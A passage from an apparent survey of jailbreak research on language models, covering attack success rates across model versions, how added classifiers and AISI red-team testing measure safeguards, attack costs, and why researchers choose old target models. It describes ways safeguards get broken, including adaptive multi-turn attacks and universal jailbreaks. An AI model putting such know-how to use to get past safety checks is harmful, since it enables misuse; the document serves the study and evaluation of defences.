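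Twenty of the 30 attacks still succeeded on at least half of the requests against six or more of the ten victim models, and 13 succeeded on at least 70% against six or more. An attack tested only on GPT-4o may therefore work on many models, but its success rate on GPT-4o won't show which ones.

### An average of 29.5% and a maximum of 94%

The attacks' success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. Six never worked, while the best three reached 94%, 90% and 78%.

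The mean of 29.5% is the expected success rate for an attacker who picks one of the 30 attacks at random. An attacker who tries them all and keeps the best one would succeed on 94% of requests. The mean also depends on which attacks the researchers included. Adding 30 attacks that never worked would lower it to about 15% without making GPT-5.1 any safer.

If OpenAI completely blocked the most successful attack, the mean would fall by only three points, to about 26%, and an attacker could switch to the next most successful one and still succeed on 90% of requests. If OpenAI blocked that one too, the mean would fall to about 23% and the maximum to 78%. A defender who tracked only the mean would see steady progress, even though a well-informed attacker could still succeed on most requests.

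GPT-OSS-120B is a more extreme case. Half of the attacks never worked on it and only five reached a 20% success rate, but one succeeded on 82% of requests. It is about three times as robust as GPT-5.1 when judged by the mean success rate, but similarly robust when judged by the maximum. In their ICML 2026 talk, Fang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to argue that a model has no single robustness score that applies to every attack.

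The mean can still show whether a change in training helped against many kinds of attack or only one, and it is less sensitive than the maximum to a single lucky result. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has more reason to look at the maximum.

Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its own paper, and some attacks used far more text per request than others. The ranking therefore doesn't compare the attacks on equal terms, and an attack near the bottom might do better if it could use more text.

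### Newer versions of the same model

Huang and colleagues ran their 11 attacks on 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family. However, the attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones. The researchers attribute this to small models failing to follow complicated instructions and producing muddled answers. A low success rate on a small model can therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than better safety training.

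Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, found no such steady improvement. They ran four attacks on ten models, with 500 prompts per attack, and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table compares older and newer models from three families, with results averaged over the four attacks.

| Older model | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39% | Llama 3.1 8B | 63% |
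| Llama 2 70B | 28% | Llama 3.1 70B | 51% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 67% | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | GPT-4 Turbo | 46% |

Llama 3.1 was easier to jailbreak than the Llama 2 model of similar size in seven of the eight comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo was harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 Turbo under three of the four attacks.

Wei and colleagues suggest that Meta gave up some resistance to jailbreaks to make Llama 3 more helpful. That fits Llama 2's tendency to refuse harmless requests in JailbreakBench. A model that refuses so much will do well in a jailbreak test but frustrate users, which gives its developer good reason to make the next version less cautious.

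The two studies may disagree because they defined success differently. Wei and colleagues counted any unsafe response, whereas Huang and colleagues required a complete answer. They also used different attacks. With only four attacks, one unusual result can change a model's average substantially. On Llama 2 70B, for example, one attack succeeded only 1% of the time, and without it the average would be 37% instead of 28%.

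Llama 2 is outdated, but in this test it was harder to jailbreak than its successor. A paper that tests an attack only on Llama 2 may therefore overstate how well the attack works on GPT-5.1 and understate how well it works on Llama 3.1.

### Reruns on models from 2026

The newest model in any of these reruns is Claude Fable 5.1. Franco (2026) tested it and two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four published families of attack, two of which Franco ran on all three models. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

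The success rates on the two families tested on all three models were 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. No family exceeded 9% on any model.

One automated attack from December 2023 appears in both this study and Jailbreak Foundry. The paper that introduced it reported a 94% success rate on GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues got 86% when they repeated that test, but 0% on GPT-5.1. Franco got between 5% and 9% on the three Claude models. The Claude tests used different prompts and a stricter panel of judges, so their results are not directly comparable with the others. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is harder to attribute to differences in measurement, because both tests used AdvBench and a judge from the GPT-4 family.

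Single-digit success rates can still add up to many harmful answers. The panel confirmed 1,282 from Fable 5.1 alone, and an automated attacker elicited them without help from a human expert.

Attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on its predecessor, Fable 5, though Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size. Franco used a newer model to write the attack prompts for Fable 5.1, and a better attacker could have raised the success rate. Fable 5 also gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, the two models' rates were much closer for one of the attack families, but not for the other.

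The comparison with Opus 4.8 is even weaker, because its ranking depends on how many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 was the least robust of the three models if one or two votes were enough, but Fable 5.1 was the least robust if three or more were required. Fable 5 was the most robust at every threshold.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, also found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a newer version of a model could be easier to break. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in one area of harm. Out of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, more were universal on Grok 4.5 than on the earlier Grok 4.3. However, Grok 4.5 had improved on biological threats, where they no longer found any universal jailbreaks.

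They also tested current flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026. Of the same 1,000 attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models were current, so the developer mattered more than whether the model was new.

### Old attacks and adaptive attackers

If an old attack has a low success rate when rerun on a newer model, that is good evidence that the attack no longer works there, but much weaker evidence that the model would withstand an attack designed for it.

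Researchers who develop new attacks still report high success rates on recent models. ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes a new attack that succeeded on 53% of harmful goals against GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method. *Jailbreak Mimicry* reports a success rate of 81% on GPT-OSS-20B, the model its author used to tune the attack, and between 33% and 79.5% on three other models. Another attack, by He and Li, also had a high reported success rate on large commercial models.

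These results don't contradict the reruns. The 13% for an existing method on GPT-5 is consistent with the poor results of older attacks on GPT-5.1, and the 53% shows that a new attack can succeed far more often. GPT-OSS-20B is a smaller model than GPT-OSS-120B, so the 81% doesn't directly contradict the 120B model's mean of 9%, but it does show that a low average for one model in a family doesn't mean the others are as resistant.

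Old attacks do badly partly because companies block well-known prompts. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to fail for this reason, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. Blocking may also explain why GCG's success rate dropped after JailbreakBench released its prompts. Fang and colleagues partly avoided the problem because their rebuilt attacks generate new prompts.

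Even when a jailbreak method generates new prompts, it uses settings that researchers chose for an earlier model. They picked the wording, the number of tries and often a helper model based on what worked on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An attacker targeting GPT-5.1 can adjust these settings for that model. Helper models also improve, so a method from 2023 may become stronger without any change to its design. Franco recognized this possibility when the attacker model changed between rounds.

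An adaptive attacker uses each response to decide what to try next. In Franco's tests, fixed templates succeeded in no more than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested with them. Attacks that revised their prompts after a refusal accounted for most of the confirmed successes on those models, and they usually succeeded within the first few revisions.

Cisco's *proprietary problems* gives a similar warning based on tests of 15 models. Attacks on two of them succeeded 2% and 3% of the time when the attacker sent a single message, but 11% and 25% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation. Three other models were easier to break with a single message. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

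Choosing attacks carefully can matter as much as adapting them. Timm and colleagues first combined attack ingredients at random, then asked an experienced tester to build 500 attacks from the same ingredients. The share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stayed at zero for the other two models.

That zero applies only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a prompt by repeatedly querying the target model, although they note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zero also covers only universal jailbreaks, and Franco got harmful answers from Fable 5 to individual requests. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the results as a floor and warns that a model without a universal jailbreak "is not certified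 secure".

Reruns rely on fixed attacks largely because adaptive ones are expensive. An adaptive attack needs a new search for each target model, and Timm and colleagues judged this too expensive for the hundreds of combinations they wanted to test. Franco abandoned one adaptive attack on Fable 5.1 after running out of credit. Fixed attacks are therefore the easiest to repeat on every new model, but they are also the most likely to make it look safe.

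## How guarded commercial systems fare in expert testing

Most published success rates are for a model without filters, or for a commercial one whose filters the researchers could not see. A company that sells a chatbot needs to know how well its whole product resists someone determined to misuse it.

### What a product adds to the model

Some developers filter prompts and answers and also monitor the model's hidden reasoning for signs that it is about to comply with a harmful request. Slower safeguards include monitoring across many conversations, account bans, and bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting ways past the safeguards.

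Researchers who test a model through its programming interface may meet only some of these layers. For example, a classifier built to stop help with biological weapons is irrelevant to most of the requests in AdvBench, so an AdvBench result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Monitoring that takes weeks to flag an account may never affect a team that finishes its experiment in a few days. Companies also choose which of their systems get the most advanced safeguards, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has studied more than 30 leading systems.

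While Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) were comparing 17 attacks for *JailbreakRadar*, OpenAI warned them that it prohibited any content about child endangerment, whatever the purpose, and that it logged and reported such submissions. They dropped the category, so their benchmark has no results for a topic that OpenAI policed especially strictly.

### Adding defences in published benchmarks

Chu and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, ran their attacks on nine models, from Vicuna 7B to DeepSeek-V3. They used the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues later criticized, saying that some were harmless. They then added eight defences, first separately and then together. Prompt Guard, for example, is a small classifier that checks the prompt for signs of a jailbreak, while Llama Guard 3 checks for harmful content. The table shows mean success rates for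 seven of the attacks.

| Attack | No added defence | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with random search | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |
| Hand-written template (AIM) | 62% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 17% | 2% |

Across the 16 attacks in this part of the study, the mean success rate fell from 51% with no added defence to 7% with all eight defences. The random-search attack, the strongest against undefended models, fell to 0%, while DrAttack rose from fifth place to first. A paper that ranks attacks on undefended models may therefore lead defenders to prioritise the wrong attacks.

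The success rates of seven attacks fell to 0%, and all seven are well-known jailbreak prompts or start from one. Chu and colleagues explain that the resulting variants are easy to detect because they look alike. A new prompt that resembles none of them might do much better. Plain requests, with no attack added, succeeded 42% of the time on undefended models. Prompt Guard was probably reacting more to the familiar wording of the attacks than to the harm in the requests.

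Chu and colleagues also repeated the black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. In mid-February, OpenAI switched the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" from a June 2023 version to a January 2024 one. Every attack except PAIR then became less successful, and the hand-written templates largely stopped working. GPT-4 stayed on one version throughout, and its results changed little. But Evertz and colleagues found the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 worse at keeping a secret than its November 2023 predecessor, so an update may help against one kind of attack and not another.

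*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, introduces a set of tests called Security Cube. Most of the team is at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and one member works at Microsoft. They ran 13 attacks on ten models. The mean success rate ranged from 62% on Mistral 7B to 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 23%. However, the most successful attack worked on 68.5% of requests to o1-mini and 79.5% of requests to Claude.

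Xu and colleagues then tested five defences, one at a time, but only on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives the average cut in success rates across the 13 attacks, calculated from their published figures. A cut of 100% would mean the defence stopped every attack that had worked on the undefended model.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the system message | 31% | 91% | 1.4 seconds |
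| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 0.8 seconds |
| Hidden State Guard (reads internal activity) | 88% | 92% | 3.2 seconds |
| Aligner (rewrites answers) | 45% | 39% | 29.7 seconds |
| Circuit Breakers (further training) | 71% | 77% | 0.2 seconds |

The same safety reminder was about three times as effective on Llama as on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's safety training was too weak for a reminder to reinforce, so a defence tested on one model may seem effective because of that model's own training. Hidden State Guard was the most effective defence, cutting the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. But ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over a conversation, kept more than half of its success on both.

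These benchmarks show that extra layers matter, but they test only layers that academics can obtain and install. Companies' own classifiers are usually private, so outsiders can test them only as part of the product.

### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

AISI's red team poses as attackers and tries to extract answers that break a company's policies. It works with the leading AI companies and helps them fix the weaknesses it finds. This probably gives it better access than most academics have, but it makes the institute depend on the companies' cooperation.

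The red team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) was small.

To show how much safeguards had improved, AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier one, using a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

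Two systems are too few to establish a trend. AISI does not name them, so they may come from different companies, one of which had invested more in its safeguards. The 10-minute figure also depended on somebody having published a working attack. Without one, the earlier system would have taken longer to break, even with the same safeguards.

Protection was very uneven. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. AISI also found that systems sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team described a single model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. A paper that attacks a commercial model with general harmful requests may therefore not test the area where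 the model is best defended.

### Why hours and success rates do not convert

An attack success rate is the share of requests on which a finished attack works, while expert hours measure how long that attack takes to build. In AISI's comparison, the two finished attacks performed similarly, so success rates alone would have shown little difference between the systems. Two products might also each block 95% of a library of old attacks, even if an expert can break one in ten minutes and needs a week to break the other.

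A conversion is possible in one special case. If an attacker tries attacks at random from a fixed pool, and each costs the same to test, then:

expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak = cost of testing one attack ÷ share of attacks that are universal

Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak among attacks they assembled at random. About one attack in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After correcting for attacks that largely duplicate one another, they estimated the cost at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none in 1,000 attacks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%, so they could say only that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

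An expert uses each failure to decide what to try next, so the chance of success changes between attempts and the formula no longer applies. Converting AISI's seven hours into a success rate would require knowing how the tester's chances changed over that time, and those changes would differ for another tester.

Hours are also a rough measure. They depend on the expert's skill and on what other people have already published, and a single test gives no margin of error. A success rate for a fixed attack is much easier to reproduce. But hours are closer to what a defender wants to know, because the longer an attacker has to work, the more chances the company has to notice. AISI adds that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay misuse until society has had time to prepare, even if someone eventually gets past them.

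### Tests from 2026

In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack it had developed got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Human testers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. A defence that takes people thousands of hours to break may therefore offer much less protection against automated attacks. AISI advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because this attack is hard to stop by examining each interaction separately.

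By May, AISI's red team had also broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is far longer than the 10 minutes it took to jailbreak the model in *State of Jailbreaks* on topics outside biology. OpenAI may have extended its stronger protections to hacking, but the two figures come from different tests and possibly from different companies' products.

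Timm and colleagues had no special access and used the public programming interfaces of all four companies, so their attacks were subject to whatever filters the companies had placed there. They sent each attack as a message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and did not test the models as agents. FAR.AI has a stake in the results because it based the tests on a minimum safeguard standard that it promotes. It gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct factual errors.

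The paper's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. When the team checked its automated judge against human labels for 600 responses, the judge wrongly marked only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates held for the strongest attacks, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would be expected to score only about 69%, below the 75% the team required for a universal jailbreak. The missed successes are unlikely to explain the gap between the companies, though. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks in the tests either.

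Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He has an interest in defending Gemini, but the objection is reasonable because Timm and colleagues judged whether answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, not whether they were correct. The team replied that recent research finds no "jailbreak tax" (a drop in accuracy caused by the jailbreak) on the most capable models, so attackers may not lose much accuracy.

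The tests took place in June and July 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 were available, so they can't show how well those models' safeguards work.

A narrower jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, three days after Anthropic released it, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to find a few known software flaws and, once, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to the security company F5 (2026). Anthropic objected that every deployed model has narrow jailbreaks like this one, and that it did not justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

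Access returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to F5, it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time in Anthropic's own tests, though it also flagged some legitimate coding requests. Anthropic had a stake in the result, and blocking a known technique is weak evidence that the classifier will block new ones.

The classifier also complicates outside testing, because it sends flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Researchers who attack Fable 5 with hacking requests could mistake Opus 4.8's refusals for Fable 5's. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 about two weeks after the change, so their hacking result applies to a better-guarded product than the Fable 5 that Anthropic released in June.

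Companies' own accounts of their safeguards are also limited because, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show progress, but not whether the new model is secure or how it compares with a competitor's.

### What closed systems hide from researchers

Rando's complaint that closed, layered products protect users but make independent evaluation harder also applies to AISI's results. The 40-fold increase could have come from a model that had become much harder to fool, or from a new classifier in front of a model that was no more robust than before. The difference matters to researchers trying to learn how to train robust models, even if it may not matter to customers.

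AISI's other findings suggest that much of the improvement comes from the added layers. It credits recent progress to extra safeguards that several companies have deployed, including better safety training and monitoring. It has seen much less progress on open-weight models, whose users can switch off any separate filters. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

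Outsiders can't check much of this. AISI withholds the names of the two systems in its main comparison, and the companies decide whether it may test their unreleased models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI access to new models. Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month.

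Anthropic could help to show how much of Fable 5's protection comes from the model itself and how much from the safeguards it adds. It gives trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos, which AI Safety Newsletter describes as the same model without the safeguards. One of those organisations could run the same attacks on both and compare the success rates.

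## Why authors choose the models they do

Audits show a pattern in the models researchers test, but not what causes it. Gringras and Salahshoor, who ran the largest audit, write that they "do not know why exactly researchers chose" the models they did. They suggest slow publishing and the cost of access as possible reasons but don't estimate the effect of either. They say the word "misrepresentation" in their subtitle doesn't imply bad faith.

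Their counts suggest that some of the causes extend beyond jailbreak research. In the fields they studied, which include medicine, law and education, GPT-4 was the most common main model from early 2024 until the third quarter of 2025, and GPT-4o led for the next two quarters. GPT-4o was also the usual target in late 2025 on Fang and colleagues' list of attacks. Researchers testing models on medical questions had no earlier jailbreak to beat and little reason to fear a ban for harmful prompts, yet they often chose the same model as jailbreak researchers.

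### Old tables and default victims

Papers usually compare a new attack with older ones in a table, which is easiest if all the attacks were tested on the same models. Researchers give this reason in at least one paper, *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025), where they say that they follow the settings of two papers from 2023 and 2024. They therefore compared their attack with four older ones on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Llama 2, the newest of these models, was 22 months old when the paper appeared in May 2025.

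Cui and colleagues also attacked newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, but they used their own prompts and left the older attacks out of those results tables. On AdvBench, their attack had a success rate of 98% against GPT-3.5 and 83% against Claude 2, as scored by an automated judge. On their own question prompts, it had a success rate of 49% against Claude 3 and 47% against Llama 3.1, as scored by human readers. Because the prompts and judges differed, the drop may not be due to the newer models. Still, readers who look only at the comparison with earlier attacks will not see results for those models.

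A paper that compares its own attack with four earlier ones has to run all five on each model it adds. Beyer and colleagues report that researchers often have to rebuild or rerun every earlier attack in their own setup to make a fair comparison. Shared toolkits could reduce this work, but many researchers avoid them because they find them inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn. Universities and conferences also give little credit for maintaining such software. The extra work plausibly keeps old models in use as targets, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

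Researchers inherit other settings too. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, even when they standardize the prompts and the judge. *MT-JailBench* (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks with their original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions, and then limited all five to ten. On GPT-4o, one attack's success rate fell from 65% to 31%, while another's rose from 74% to 79%.

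Authors also take target models from benchmarks. For example, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), who developed the random-search attack, later attacked HarmBench's R2D2. They borrowed this model even though, according to Beyer and colleagues, they wrote their own attack code instead of using a standard toolkit. They also tested newer models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

A default victim can also be new. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) attacked GPT-OSS-20B in September, the month after OpenAI released it, because a competition on Kaggle, a data-science website, had specified that model. Defaults become a problem when nobody updates them. Jailbreak Foundry's ten victims were fairly current when Fang and colleagues chose them, but the newest is GPT-5.1.

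Readers can rarely tell from a list of target models why researchers chose them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning turned off. Researchers might choose these models to match earlier papers, to save money or to compare several generations.

To test whether authors inherit their choice of models from earlier work, someone could check whether papers share more target models with the studies they compare themselves to than with other papers from the same month. The retirement of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scheduled for October 2026, is also a natural experiment. If researchers mainly want to compare their results with older tables, they should replace the two with other models from those tables, such as Llama 2. If they used the two only out of habit, they may switch to whatever OpenAI is selling by then.

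### What the queries cost

The cost of the victim's answers is roughly:

number of prompts × queries per prompt × tokens per answer × price per token

PAIR is one of the less compute-intensive automated attacks. Beyer and colleagues put its maximum at 60 answers from the target model per prompt, with 500 tokens per answer by default. For 100 prompts, that is up to 6,000 answers and 3 million tokens.

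GCG runs about 256,000 candidate inputs through the model for every prompt. Cui and colleagues report that a successful GCG jailbreak on Llama 2 takes 565 seconds on average, or about 16 hours for 100 prompts.

The table gives rough costs based on these figures. The prices are illustrative round numbers: $0.20 per million output tokens for a small open model, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for a flagship, and $2 an hour to rent a graphics processor.

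| Attack on 100 prompts | Small open model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, 500-token answers | $0.60 | $75 |
| PAIR, plus 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer | not applicable | $375 |
| A search as large as GCG's | $31 | $12,800 |

The PAIR figures leave out the cost of input text and of running the attacking and judging models. The last flagship figure covers only the cost of reading 25.6 million inputs of 100 tokens each, and it is hypothetical because GCG needs gradients that a closed model doesn't expose. PAIR usually costs less than the maximum. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 35 queries per successful jailbreak for PAIR and 26 for TAP, including calls to the attacking model.

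At these prices, most research groups can afford one PAIR run on a flagship. Costs rise when a team runs five attacks on four flagships, repeats each run to estimate random error, and pays for failed versions of its own method. With hidden reasoning, those 20 runs would cost $7,500 at PAIR's maximum, and running each three times would cost $22,500.

*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports spending about $600 on commercial APIs for the main experiments and $150 on development. About $400 of the $600 went to the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only $200 to the seven commercial target models. Most of those seven were low-tier or old models, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

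Using flagship models as victims would have raised only the victims' share of the bill. Huang and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o at about 17 times that of GPT-4o mini, which is why they used the smaller model as their judge. If the victim models had cost 17 times as much, their share would have been about $3,400, and the judge would still have cost $400. This probably overstates the increase, since one of the seven victims, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was not a low-tier model.

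Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their leaderboard because of cost, and Franco cut one test short for the same reason. But researchers can also save money by using fewer prompts. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used only 40 to 159 prompts from larger sets, and say that limited resources are one common reason.

Cost is a better explanation for attacking small models than for attacking old ones. Tan and colleagues, for example, chose Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were cheap but much newer than GPT-4o. A funder could test how much cost matters by giving API credits to randomly chosen applicants and comparing the models they attack with those the other applicants attack. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that without such support, independent academics may be left with older models that are available for free, while a few well-funded groups with close ties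 to industry test the newest ones.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

A researcher who attacks a commercial model usually breaks the provider's rules. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that companies don't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Companies can respond by closing accounts or taking legal action.

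*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that most independent safety testing concentrated on Meta's models, such as Llama 2, and OpenAI's, such as ChatGPT. Researchers liked Llama because they could run it on their own machines without the risk of having an account closed. They chose OpenAI's models because these were capable, widely used and available through an API. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but many researchers were still cautious about testing its models.

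Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects on the same company's models.

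This evidence comes from the team's own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. The team calls the sample imperfect because it leaves out people who gave up on safety research or never started. Those people may have been the most worried about suspension, so the sample could understate the problem. But the team was also arguing for better protection, which gave it a reason to emphasize the cases it knew about.

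Longpre and colleagues observe that many researchers wait until somebody else has tested a system, then keep their own work close to that precedent. Researchers may therefore reuse an older target model because it seems safer, since earlier authors attacked it without losing their accounts. This is only a plausible explanation, because Longpre and colleagues did not compare the ages of the models.

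Some companies run researcher-access programmes, which may include free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues report that places are limited, that applicants may never hear back, and that personal connections seem to help. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that less prominent researchers worry about losing both their accounts and the chance of future jobs at these companies.

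Longpre and colleagues ask companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would be a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts, either by having an independent body such as a university approve researchers in advance or by giving them a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft, though the scope remained unclear.

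In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organizations that adopt it promise to take no legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The safe harbour covers only systems the organization owns or controls. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer in its announcement but does not say that Anthropic, or any other AI developer, has adopted the new terms.

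CyberScoop compares HackerOne's standard with a US Justice Department policy, announced four years earlier, against prosecuting good-faith security research. That policy concerns criminal charges, so it doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing an account.

Providers' rules have clearly affected some experiments. For example, a warning from OpenAI led Chu and colleagues to drop a category of requests. Fear of suspension could also explain why a researcher attacks Llama instead of a commercial model. It explains less well why a researcher attacks GPT-4o instead of GPT-5, since OpenAI can close the account in either case. If access affects which models researchers choose, the models of a company that adopts a strong safe harbour should begin to appear in more attack papers than its competitors' models do.

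### Results that are easier to publish

A team whose attack succeeds on 90% of requests to GPT-4o and none to GPT-5.1 has an obvious reason to lead with the GPT-4o result. This could easily happen, since six of the 30 attacks in Fang and colleagues' study never worked on GPT-5.1. Published success rates mostly held up when repeated, so authors who select favourable results are more likely to do so by choosing which models to attack, or by dropping failed projects, than by exaggerating the figures.

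Tan and colleagues' headline rate, which leaves out the harder commercial models, is a mild and openly stated form of this selection.

Reviewers may encourage the same behaviour. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for major language technology conferences, warns reviewers not to reject papers just because the results are negative or fail to beat the best existing ones. It also discourages them from demanding every extra experiment they can think of. The University of Edinburgh's *Advice on reviewing* (2025) reproduces the categories from a collection of poorly reasoned review comments, including "Missing Comparison", "Results Negative" and "Not SOTA" (not state of the art). Such reviews are evidently common enough for organizers to write rules about them, but this evidence concerns language research in general, not jailbreak papers.

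Reviewers who ask for more comparisons may encourage authors to keep testing old models, because most of the attacks available for comparison have results on those models. ACL Rolling Review says that asking for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if it bears directly on the paper's claim, and it gives good reasons, including how little outsiders know about such models. Authors who tested only Llama 2 could cite this rule if a reviewer asked for results on GPT-5.1, provided they had made no claims about commercial products. But they could not rely on precedent alone, since reviewers may challenge a method they consider unsound even if earlier papers used it.

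Gringras and Salahshoor tested a related idea in other fields. They expected papers that concluded AI performed badly to have used models further behind the best available. In 12,660 papers, the difference was −0.29 points on their capability scale (95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20), so they found no support for the idea. This result is weak evidence about jailbreak papers, because the same old model that makes AI look less capable in those fields can make an attack look more effective.

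Authors may also have an incentive to attack new models, since breaking a company's latest flagship attracts more attention than breaking Llama 2. If they choose which models to report based on their results, they would write about new models when the attack works on them and fall back on older ones when it doesn't.

It's impossible to tell from published papers alone how often researchers leave out models on which their attacks failed, because those tests may never be reported. Researchers could register their target models before running an experiment, which would expose any later omissions. Conferences could also compare the target models in accepted and rejected submissions, including the attack success rate on each model.

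### Slow publishing

A model that is current when researchers test it can be superseded by the time the paper appears. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* describe two-month review cycles, so a paper that needs two rounds will spend about four months in review, plus any time the authors take to revise it.

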